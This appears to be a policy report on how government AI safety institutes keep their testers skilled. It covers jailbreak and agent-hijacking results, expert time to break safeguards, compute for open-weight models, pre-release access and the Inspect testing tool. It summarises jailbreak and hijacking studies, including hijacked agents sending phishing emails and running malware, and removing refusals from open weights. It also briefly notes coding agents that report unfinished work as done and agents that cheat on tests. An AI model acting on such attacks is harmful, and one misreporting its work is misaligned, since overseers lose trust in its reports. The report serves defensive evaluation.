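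FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, compared how well developers had blocked known attacks (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It collected more than 60 published techniques, used software to combine them, and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

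| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

The cost figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Finding no universal jailbreaks in two of the models doesn't prove that they are secure, because FAR.AI didn't try more complex and expensive attacks. The published techniques would have given a tester no universal jailbreak in these two models, but a tester who had discarded them could have missed hundreds in the other two.

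New attacks can sometimes replace old ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester with limited time should therefore develop new attacks on the best-defended model and then try them on the others.

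Government testers still have good reason to keep using old attacks, which take little effort to try and are easy for a would-be criminal to find. If one works, the developer has probably neglected a defence that its competitors already use. The developer can copy that defence, whereas a new attack may have no known fix.

### One jailbreak, two groups of models

In autumn 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

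The technique rarely worked on the American models but almost always worked on DeepSeek's, so no single half-life could describe its loss of value. If a tester had dropped it because it no longer worked on American models, she would have missed DeepSeek's most obvious weakness. But if she had used nothing else, she might have taken the 8% as evidence that the American models were hard to break. A newer technique could have produced a much smaller gap between the two groups.

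CAISI also tested agent hijacking. Agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio doesn't show how often agents were hijacked, but if it compares average rates, the American rate was at most about 8%, because the DeepSeek rate can't exceed 100%.

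TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the companies' online services. This can only be true of the open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer GPT-5 or Opus 4 for download. The results may not hold for DeepSeek's online service, which could have extra filters.

Nine months later, testers could no longer assume that public attacks would work on a Chinese open-weight model. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), all 31 public hijacking attacks failed against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. This second test covered only one malicious task, but it let CAISI compare models that the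 public attacks could not hijack.

Public jailbreaks did little against GLM-5.2 either, and often made its answers less detailed. But the model never refused any of ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. The requests weren't openly malicious, so CAISI didn't need a jailbreak. A tester who knew a lot about jailbreaks could have missed this by testing only requests the model would normally refuse.

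High scores also offer less protection when a model's weights are public, because users can remove its trained refusals and its developer can't recall the copies. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI found that filtering worked for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

### How long experts need to break a model

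UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 it had found one in every system it had tested. The table lists these times from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Davies's talk, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| Model | Subject of the harmful requests | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
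| Earlier of two models released six months apart | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Later of those two models | Biology | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | Biology | about 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| One model, in its best-defended subject | Biology | about 5 hours |
| The same model | Other subjects | about 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, tested in spring 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |

The experts broke the earlier of the two models with a public technique, but had to invent a new one for the later model, which took about 42 times as long. At that rate of increase, a model released another six months later would have taken about 290 hours to break. GPT-5.5 took six hours. This result shows the risk of extending a trend from two models. It doesn't show that safeguards had become weaker, because UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on cyber requests rather than biology.

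The attackers had also improved. In February 2026 UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The expert time needed to jailbreak a model therefore depends on the attackers' methods as well as the model's defences, and Davies calls this measure a "pretty rough metric".

Testers can't judge a model's safeguards from its general ability. In data from a public contest, UK AISI found that scores on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies attributes most of the improvement in resistance to companies' investment in safeguards. Testers therefore need current knowledge of which safeguards each company has built and which subjects it has chosen to cover.

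Even if experts need much longer to find each jailbreak, a public team's workload may not grow by many hours. Suppose a unit tests 15 models a year in three subjects. If finding a jailbreak takes ten minutes for each model and subject, the work takes 7.5 hours a year. If it takes seven hours, the work takes 315 hours, or between eight and nine weeks of one person's time. Testing every model again after the developer changes its safeguards would double that.

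Finding people with the necessary skill is harder. The seven hours don't include the years an expert spent learning, or the research on new attacks that Davies's team does between tests. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. A unit whose staff know only public techniques might find no jailbreak in a well-defended model and overestimate how secure it is. When a unit reports that it found no jailbreak, it should state how experienced its testers were, how long they tried and which kinds of attack they used.

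The results of safeguard tests can go out of date within weeks. The Decoder reported that after UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, and UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. A testing unit needs to keep some expert time free for retesting in the last days before a release, even though it may have other models to test then.

### Whether automated tools can replace specialists

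Automated tools can try far more attacks than people can. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, the equivalent of running one GPU for 80 years. Some tools do more than reword known attacks. In *AutoRISE*, an AI agent rewrites the program that generates the attacks. A shared library of attacks also preserves old techniques when the people who know them leave.

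*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human attackers still often do better than automated methods, especially when defences change or depend on context. OpenAI used human experts and outside testers for GPT-5.6 even though it also ran a very large automated search.

FAR.AI's results give a rough idea of how much expert guidance helps. Its software made 1,000 random attacks on each model and found 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 18 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another 500 attacks on each model, which experts helped design, found 385 in Grok and 231 in Gemini. The expert-guided attacks therefore found jailbreaks at about 12 times the random rate on Grok and 26 times on Gemini. But the experts used FAR.AI's tools, and neither set of attacks found anything in the two best-defended models. This shows that experts make a search more efficient, but not that they can break models on which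 the tools fail.

The hijacking contest, which Gray Swan hosted and CAISI helped to analyse, is weaker evidence for the value of specialists than its headline result suggests. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and hijacked each of the 13 models at least once. They averaged about 19,000 attempts per model, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce about two successes per model. The contest also didn't compare the participants with automated tools.

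UK AISI combines the two approaches. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, describes four AISI experts trying to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. When the chatbot refused their manual requests, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually answered. The team still needed specialists to build and direct the algorithm.

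AI models may soon take over more of the inventive work. In December 2026 UK AISI said that two OpenAI models had carried out original security research without help while attacking a simulated company network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. A model that can do original research on breaking into an undefended network might learn to do the same for breaking another model's safeguards, though the two tasks are different.

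For now, a small unit could use software to run the published attacks and save its specialists for the best-defended models. It would also need subject-matter experts to judge the models' answers, since FAR.AI measured only whether models complied with harmful requests, not whether the answers would have helped a real attacker.

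## Practising on models: government compute, open weights and pre-release access

Specialists can keep up with attacks on models only if they have current models to attack. Government staff can pay to use a developer's commercial interface, run open-weight models on publicly owned computers, or test unreleased models under an agreement with the developer. Each option lets them see and change different things, and only open-weight models stay available if the developer withdraws consent.

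### Paying like any other customer

A commercial interface lets a tester's software send text to a model on the developer's computers, and her unit pays for the tokens. She can change the instructions, tools, memory and budget, so she can practise most elicitation skills on the best model the public can buy. An attempt in UK AISI's cyber tests cost about $10 on average. At that rate, an engineer could make 20 attempts a week all year for about $10,000.

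She can't see the weights, and developers often show only a summary of the model's reasoning. If the model refuses a request, she may not know whether its training or a separate filter caused the refusal, and the developer can change either one overnight. Her questions also end up on the company's computers, which is a problem if the test works only while the questions stay secret. In March 2026 CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

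Customers can also lose a model without warning. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's latest models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the directive came three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that Anthropic responded by disabling its Fable and Mythos models for everyone, including American customers.

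### Running a model with a trillion parameters

A tester with an open-weight model can record the activity inside it as it answers, train away its refusals, or train it further on the task she is testing. UK AISI often can't do these things with the models companies give it. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it, so a tester can also run exactly the same version two years later. She usually can't see the training data, though, and has to guess whether it included her test questions.

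The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1 TB at 8 bits per weight or 0.5 TB at 4 bits. A common server has eight chips with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total, so the 4-bit version fits on one server and the 8-bit version needs two. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can make a model worse unless its developer designed it to run that way, so a tester who chooses the smaller version to save money may underestimate the model. Most models of this size use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which makes them faster but doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different weights.

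The memory left after loading a model's weights limits how many agents can run at once. As the model processes text, it stores numbers for each token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. Suppose the model has 60 layers and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, at two bytes each. That comes to about 0.25 MB per token, or 49 GB for an agent with 200,000 tokens of context. With the 4-bit weights loaded, the server has 140 GB free, enough for two such agents. Some newer model designs compress these numbers, so the server could fit many more agents.

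Training a model further takes far more memory than running it. The usual method keeps about 16 bytes for every weight it trains, to hold the weight, the latest correction to it and a running record of earlier corrections. A trillion weights therefore need about 16 TB. Another method uses less memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. If the additional set is 1% of the size of that model, training it takes about 160 GB, plus the memory that holds the original weights.

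The table compares that type of server with one node (a single computer within a larger machine) of Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer. Each node has four chips, each with 96 GB of graphics memory, for a total of 384 GB, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. All the figures are minimums and don't allow for the text the model is processing.

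| Use of a trillion-parameter model | Memory | 640 GB servers | Isambard-AI nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 1 | 2 |
| Running it at 8 bits | 1 TB | 2 | 3 |
| Running it at 16 bits | 2 TB | 4 | 6 |
| Training a 1% addition, with the original at 8 bits | 1.16 TB | 2 | 4 |
| Training all the weights | 16 TB | 25 | 42 |

The 4-bit model would fit on a single node only if the tester accepted a loss of speed. The university lists 864 GB of memory per node, but 480 GB of that is slower memory belonging to the ordinary processors.

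A unit without access to a public machine could rent chips. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, two servers would cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 for a month of continuous use. The same money would buy about 2,900 attempts at UK AISI's average price for commercial models. Renting makes sense when staff need to look inside a model or retrain it, but it is a poor way to run an occasional test.

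Many useful exercises don't need the largest models. A model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and runs on a single chip. One engineer could train a hidden behaviour into such a model and ask a colleague to find it, or two teams could test the same model with different harnesses and compare the scores.

### Who gets time on public machines

Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips in 1,362 nodes, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The three nodes needed for the 8-bit model are about 0.2% of the machine, so staff outside UK AISI are more likely to be held up by getting permission than by a lack of capacity. UK AISI has priority access to public computing, and a minister named it among Isambard-AI's expected users, according to IT Pro's *Isambard-AI, the UK’s most powerful and sustainable supercomputer*.

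Other public bodies have to apply. Isambard-AI belongs to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers that also includes Zenith at the University of Cambridge. Through its *AIRR compute opportunity*, UKRI invites public-sector applications for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours, to use within six or 12 months. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. The smallest award would keep the 8-bit model running on 12 chips for almost six months, and the largest would let a team train all of the weights on 42 nodes for 347 days. But the priority areas are scientific, such as nuclear fusion and medical research, so a regulator who wanted to practise testing models would have to present the work as research in one of those areas.

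The AIRR's Gateway route is open to a wider range of research. In July 2025 it offered up to 10,000 GPU hours, according to SETsquared (2025), a British network that supports new companies. That is enough to run the 8-bit model for 35 days, or to train all its weights for two and a half days. Applicants also compete with start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund, each of which can receive up to a million GPU hours, or about 2% of the whole machine's yearly capacity.

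In the United States, the largest public supercomputers belong to the Energy Department's national laboratories. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, has 512 GB of graphics memory per node, so the 4-bit model would fit on one node but leave almost no memory to run it. Frontier's chips come from AMD, so engineers used to Nvidia's software would have to adapt their code. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, gives time on federal and company machines mainly to university researchers and teachers. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking shares its supercomputers among researchers, companies and public bodies. The largest, Jupiter in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's, so the calculations for Isambard-AI apply there too.

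A slow application process can cancel much of the benefit of free computing. If approval takes three months, the model staff applied to test is three months older by the time they start, unless the award lets them switch to a newer one. An award for testing whatever comes out next would therefore be more useful to a testing unit than a larger one tied to a named model.

### How much is lost by practising on open models

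Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, UK AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The length of cyber task a leading model can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind would complete tasks 36% to 55% as long as those a leading model can complete.

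The lag is less serious for staff knowledge than it sounds. If all knowledge decays with the 18-month half-life assumed earlier, results from a model four months behind have lost 14% of their value. A three-month wait for machine time extends the lag to seven months and raises the loss to 24%. The median journal article in Iacono's collection tested a model 13 months old, which corresponds to a loss of 39%. By this rough measure, someone who regularly runs open models stays more current than someone who reads journals, even with the wait.

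The skills that carry over best are those that don't depend on which company built the model. Staff can learn on an open model how to keep a long-running agent from losing its memory, spot cheating in transcripts, choose a baseline, and tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a faulty harness, then apply the same methods to a closed model. Experience of training a model further is especially valuable because staff rarely get it on closed models, and it helps them judge what an attacker could do with stolen weights.

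Knowledge of safeguards carries over poorly from open models to closed ones. A tester who had practised only on DeepSeek's models would have found that a common jailbreak worked easily, though it rarely worked on the American ones. Closed models also come with filters, account monitoring and memory features that outsiders can't download. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on one such feature. A unit that relied on open models would need at least a small budget for commercial ones, to check whether its methods still worked on them.

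### Testing before release

An agreement with a developer can give government staff access that no customer can buy. In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff can then measure what a model can do without first breaking its defences, and they can ask the developer's engineers why a test failed.

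Developers normally keep the weights on their own machines during pre-release testing, so testers can't inspect the model as closely as an open one. Testers also may not know how much the model will change before release. The testing mainly requires time from experienced staff, who have to be free when the model arrives.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The total includes tests both before and after release, so the number done on unreleased models could be much smaller. Overall, CAISI had averaged roughly two evaluations a month since the first agreements in 2024, which is a lot of practice for a few dozen people. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a working group, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

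A second route opened in June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order creates a voluntary arrangement in which developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes this as 30 days before release, but the public release may come later than the release to partners. If partners received the model a month before the public, the developer could still change the model or its safeguards during that month, after the government's 30 days had ended.

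Getting access to a model 30 days before release does little to keep staff knowledge current. If what staff learn loses half its value in 18 months, seeing a model a month early preserves about 4% of that value. The advantage of early testing is that developers can still fix the problems testers find. Access to a version without safeguards does more for the testers' own skills than the extra month does.

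Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after classified tests. The Commerce Department, where CAISSI sits, is only consulted on the design of the arrangement. The arrangement covers cyber capabilities, so tests of chemical and biological risk still depend on CAISSI's own agreements. The White House had finished the framework by early August but kept it confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to say who took part, according to CBS News. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra.

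The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. It proposes assessments by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and technical staff. This would also give more people practice on the newest models. The paper accepts that adding another assessor would take time, but calls the delay manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. However, the centres would still have a window of at most 30 days, so they would have to work alongside the NSA instead of after it.

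### When access depends on someone else

Voluntary pre-release access can break down easily, as UK AISI found in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and for the first time left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

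A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a letter from UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, saying that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either OpenAI gave Britain access after the American review, or officials had not applied the policy consistently.

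The administration soon reversed its request, The Straits Times reported on 12 October, citing the Telegraph (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also warned that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

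A few weeks without access to a model does little harm to staff expertise if the model then goes on sale. UK AISI's engineers could have started working with Claude Opus 5.5 through the commercial interface on the day it came out, though only with its safeguards in place. They could not do the same with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to a set of American organisations. A public institute may be unable to buy access to the models it most needs to understand.

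Outsiders can't easily tell how complete the institute's access is. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had from Google DeepMind. Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

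The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that can make companies provide models for testing and set conditions for their release, MLex reported in July (*UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). The European Union has gone furthest in this direction, because its AI Office can, since August, fine companies that refuse access.

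A legal power to compel access would protect testers if a company lost interest in cooperating. It would help less with an unreleased model, because the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research and development before they reach the market. It would also have done little about Mythos 5.1, because a regulator's strongest threat is to keep a model off its own market, and Anthropic wasn't offering this one in Britain. Compulsory access could also produce less useful practice than a good voluntary agreement if a company supplied the model but withheld its engineers' advice. The AI Office's power is too new for anyone to know whether companies will do this.

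### AI tools in daily work

UK AISI gives staff five days a year for learning and development, as well as money for courses and conferences, according to AISI's *Careers*. If a tester's expertise has an 18-month half-life, she would need 12 to 24 weeks of study a year to keep it current. Almost all of that would have to come from her work, including her use of AI tools to write code, search documents and check results.

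People who use a model every day learn things about it that a test can miss. Someone who has worked with a coding agent for months knows which instructions it tends to drop and when it reports unfinished work as done. She is also more likely to notice a score that looks wrong, as OpenAI's staff did with ARC-AGI-3.

Security rules can keep government staff from getting this experience. A commercial assistant sends what users type to a company's servers, so an agency may forbid its use with official documents. Classified networks have no connection to those servers. Staff who test the most sensitive capabilities may therefore spend much of their day without tools that engineers in companies routinely use.

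Politics can add to these restrictions. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons. President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also outlined a six-month phase-out of the company's tools across government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May two lawsuits over the dispute were still unresolved, but CAISI had a renegotiated agreement to test Anthropic's models. If the phase-out covered CAISI, its engineers could have been allowed to evaluate Claude but not to use it to repair their evaluation harnesses.

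Part of Executive Order 14409 works in the opposite direction by directing the Homeland Security Department to help agencies obtain AI tools for cyber defence, including the most capable models where appropriate. That would benefit security staff first, and a tester who writes evaluation code might not qualify.

An institute could give its testers a second computer, separate from official systems, for work that involves only public material. For sensitive work, it could run an open-weight assistant inside the secure network, so that no text left the building. One server with eight 80 GB chips could hold the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, though it might serve only a few people at a time if they were working with long documents. The assistant would be at least four months behind the best commercial models when installed, and it would fall further behind unless the security staff approved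 new versions quickly.

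## Publishing research and building open-source testing tools

Regular practice keeps testers familiar with new models, but a team whose work nobody else checks can repeat the same mistake for years. If the team publishes its methods, outsiders can find the mistake, as OpenAI did when it traced its model's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 to two settings in a public harness. Researchers who know the team's published work may also share unpublished results with it, and job candidates can judge whether its staff are worth learning from. Publishing also gives staff a research record they can take to their next job, which may make a government salary easier to accept.

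The evidence is best for correcting errors and very thin for recruitment. Most of it comes from UK AISI, which publishes papers and much of its software. CAISI is a contrasting case because the White House restricted its publications in 2026.

### How a test runs in Inspect

UK AISI released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, in May 2024. Each test, called a "task", has three parts, which UK AISI's *Tutorial* explains through examples. A dataset holds the samples, most of which pair a question with the right answer. A solver gets an answer from the model by asking it once or by running it as an agent. A scorer then grades the model's answer.

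| Example | Sample | Solver | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security advice | A question, such as how to store passwords, with a reference answer | Asks the model once for a short reply | A model judges whether the reply matches the reference |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | The start of a scene and four possible continuations | Sets out the options and asks for one | Compares the chosen letter with the right one |
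| Capture-the-flag | A hacking challenge and the files it needs | Runs an agent with a command line and Python | Looks for the hidden text in the agent's answer |

A tester runs the capture-the-flag task with one command that names the task and the model. Inspect sets up an isolated Linux machine for each challenge, copies in the files and passes the instructions to the model. The model then repeatedly chooses a command, runs it and reads the result. It has up to three attempts to submit the correct text, and the run ends after 30 messages at most. The scorer checks the answer, and Inspect saves a log of the messages and scores. To test a different model, the tester changes only the model's name in the command.

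She can then read the log in a browser, turn it into a table for statistics, or have another model search the transcripts for refusals and other problems. She can also replace the example's agent with a commercial one, such as Claude Code, while keeping the same challenges and scorer. She may therefore need only a new solver when elicitation methods change.

Copying an example saves time, but it also copies the settings. A limit of 30 messages keeps down the cost of running a tutorial, but it would cut off a long attack early. UK AISI has allowed 50 million tokens per attempt in its own cyber tests. In a task like the security example, the model under test also grades its own answers unless the tester names another grader. If she compared two models this way, the higher score might only mean that one model was a more lenient grader. She can change both settings in Inspect, but she has to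 know that they matter.

### Who uses Inspect and who maintains it

METR has built its own open-source testing platform on top of Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, replaced its in-house software with Inspect after a three-month trial, and said the new features would have taken it months to build. Other government institutions also use Inspect. A UK AISI researcher quoted in Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* said CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, on code from Inspect's public library of tests.

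By mid-2026 more than 240 people had contributed code to Inspect, up from the figure of just over 50 that UK AISI reported in November 2024. The total probably includes UK AISI's own engineers, and it doesn't show how much each person did. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* describes an outside contributor who worked for seven months and had 56 changes accepted across Inspect and related projects, including one that added support for Gemini's ability to operate a computer.

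The public library, Inspect Evals, has more than 120 evaluations and more than 200 tasks, according to its *About the Register*. UK AISI says it has more than 200 evaluations, but was probably counting tasks, since one evaluation can contain several. The library had just over 70 evaluations in July 2025, when *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) described eight months of running it. The number of evaluations therefore grew by about 70% in the ten months to May 2026.

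A testing tool soon becomes useless if nobody updates it for new models. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 versions of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026. They added support for GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers also fixed faults that could have distorted results. With OpenAI's reasoning models, Inspect had been compacting the agent's history too early because it counted some of the reasoning twice. Two scorers had also given full marks whenever cleaning up the expected answer left it blank. A unit that writes its own software has to find faults like these itself.

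Frequent updates can make results harder to compare. One October version changed the order of text and images in some prompts, and according to the changelog, scores may shift when testers rerun those tests. Testers comparing this month's model with last month's should therefore use the same version of Inspect for both.

Other governments have also released tools. Singapore's Moonshot, which dates from 2024, combines ready-made tests with tools for attacking a model, though it is unclear how often its developers still update it. CAISI released code that tests only for agent hijacking, whereas Inspect can run almost any test. A tool can stay available for download long after its developers stop maintaining it, so a unit should check when they last added a new model.

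Inspect is only part of what a testing unit needs. UK AISI's Engineering Playbook describes the rest of its set-up, including how to isolate dangerous tests, control spending on commercial models and run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. A new institute could use it to avoid some of UK AISI's early mistakes. UK AISI calls the playbook a snapshot and plans to keep updating it.

### Corrections from outside

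UK AISI gets useful corrections from outside. Art O'Cathain, a software engineer there, said that bug reports and requests from users of the library had been very useful in guiding Inspect's development. A member of the chemistry and biology team said the library let him quickly test ideas about new models. Both comments appear in a 2025 funding appeal by Arcadia Impact, which maintains the library under contract to UK AISI, so they are probably more favourable than average.

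The appeal also reports complaints from six UK AISI and two CAISI staff. Some tests crashed, while others seemed to work but failed to detect cheating or gave the model badly configured tools. An update to other software could change how a test behaved without anyone noticing. Users who didn't trust a test had to check it themselves, so several teams could spend time finding the same fault. Like the praise, these complaints helped Arcadia's case for more money, but they are specific enough to be credible.

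CAISI also published draft guidelines on automated evaluations for public comment and received about 400 submissions on the security of agents, according to NIST (2026). Such comments can improve a document or a tool, but it is less clear how much they teach the staff. An institute could find out by recording each outside correction and whether any of its testers already knew about the problem.

### Research partners and unpublished work

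UK AISI often collaborates on its published research with the companies whose models it tests. Beaumont says the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards found dozens of vulnerabilities in 2025. The institute also agreed a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. An institute that couldn't publish would find it hard to join such a partnership.

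In the same year, UK AISI published its first paper in *Science*, a study of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants. Running a study that large probably teaches staff more about lasting skills, such as experimental design, than about the latest models.

CAISI had research agreements with METR, RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and others that allowed it to get private tests and data. These agreements don't show that publishing attracts partners, because an institute can also offer money, computing or a role in government testing, and some partners may have signed for those reasons.

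An institute can also see unpublished ideas by awarding grants. On 19 February 2026, UK AISI announced the first 60 projects in its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. New partners had brought total funding to £27 million. That would average £450,000 per project if all of it went to the first 60, though some may be for later rounds.

Beaumont says UK AISI's programmes for outside researchers attracted thousands of proposals in 2025. Staff who read them can learn what researchers plan to try before any results exist. This keeps the institute's own scientists current only if they do some of the reading. If outside reviewers choose the projects and administrators manage the grants, the funding may advance the field without teaching those scientists anything.

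### Candidates and careers

Most of the evidence on recruitment comes from individual careers. One software engineer joined Arcadia's engineering group as a volunteer in July 2024 and was its main senior contractor on the library from January 2025. Abbas and colleagues also organised volunteers into five-week groups to add new tests. An employer can learn more from months of someone's code than from an interview, and the volunteers learn a skill that testing institutes need.

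Another engineer left UK AISI's cyber team after 20 months and was due to become the library's technical lead. UK AISI uses the library, so it could still benefit from what he knew. But the skills and public record that attract someone to an institute can also help them find a better-paid job elsewhere. Neither career shows that published research persuaded anyone to join UK AISI or stay longer.

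Publishing alone doesn't solve recruitment. In March 2026, while CAISI was still publishing, NIST asked its advisory committee how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. The question covered all of NIST, so it doesn't show that CAISI in particular had a shortage.

### The halt in the United States

CAISI used to publish in much the same way as UK AISI, and the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024. In June 2026, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI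 safety*.

The halt may not have covered everything at first, because CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 probably came out after the order to stop. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, raised a narrower issue, asking the commerce secretary why CAISI no longer published information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

The argument for secrecy is national security. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can carry out cyber-attacks, and a detailed assessment could show an attacker which model to use and what it does best, or reveal a weakness before the developer has fixed it. The White House didn't make this argument in detail. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Cairncross was protecting the American people while promoting innovation. Some officials thought the halt was also a sign that he and his allies wanted more say over model testing.

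Ted Budd, a Republican senator, pointed out in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that the order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. He argued that open findings help later researchers and strengthen the field. His office said he wanted CAISI to resume publishing.

Other critics were more concerned about accountability. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the government should publicly explain its AI safety decisions, given their consequences. CBS News reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the White House to release its confidential framework for testing frontier models. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had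 sued for them.

The security argument against publishing is strong for an attack that still works, but much weaker for most of what a testing unit learns. A paper on how many attempts a test needs, or on how agents cheat, gives an attacker little help. CAISI had published research on cheating before the halt. The government could have withheld the sensitive parts of each assessment until developers had fixed the problems, and let staff keep publishing their methods.

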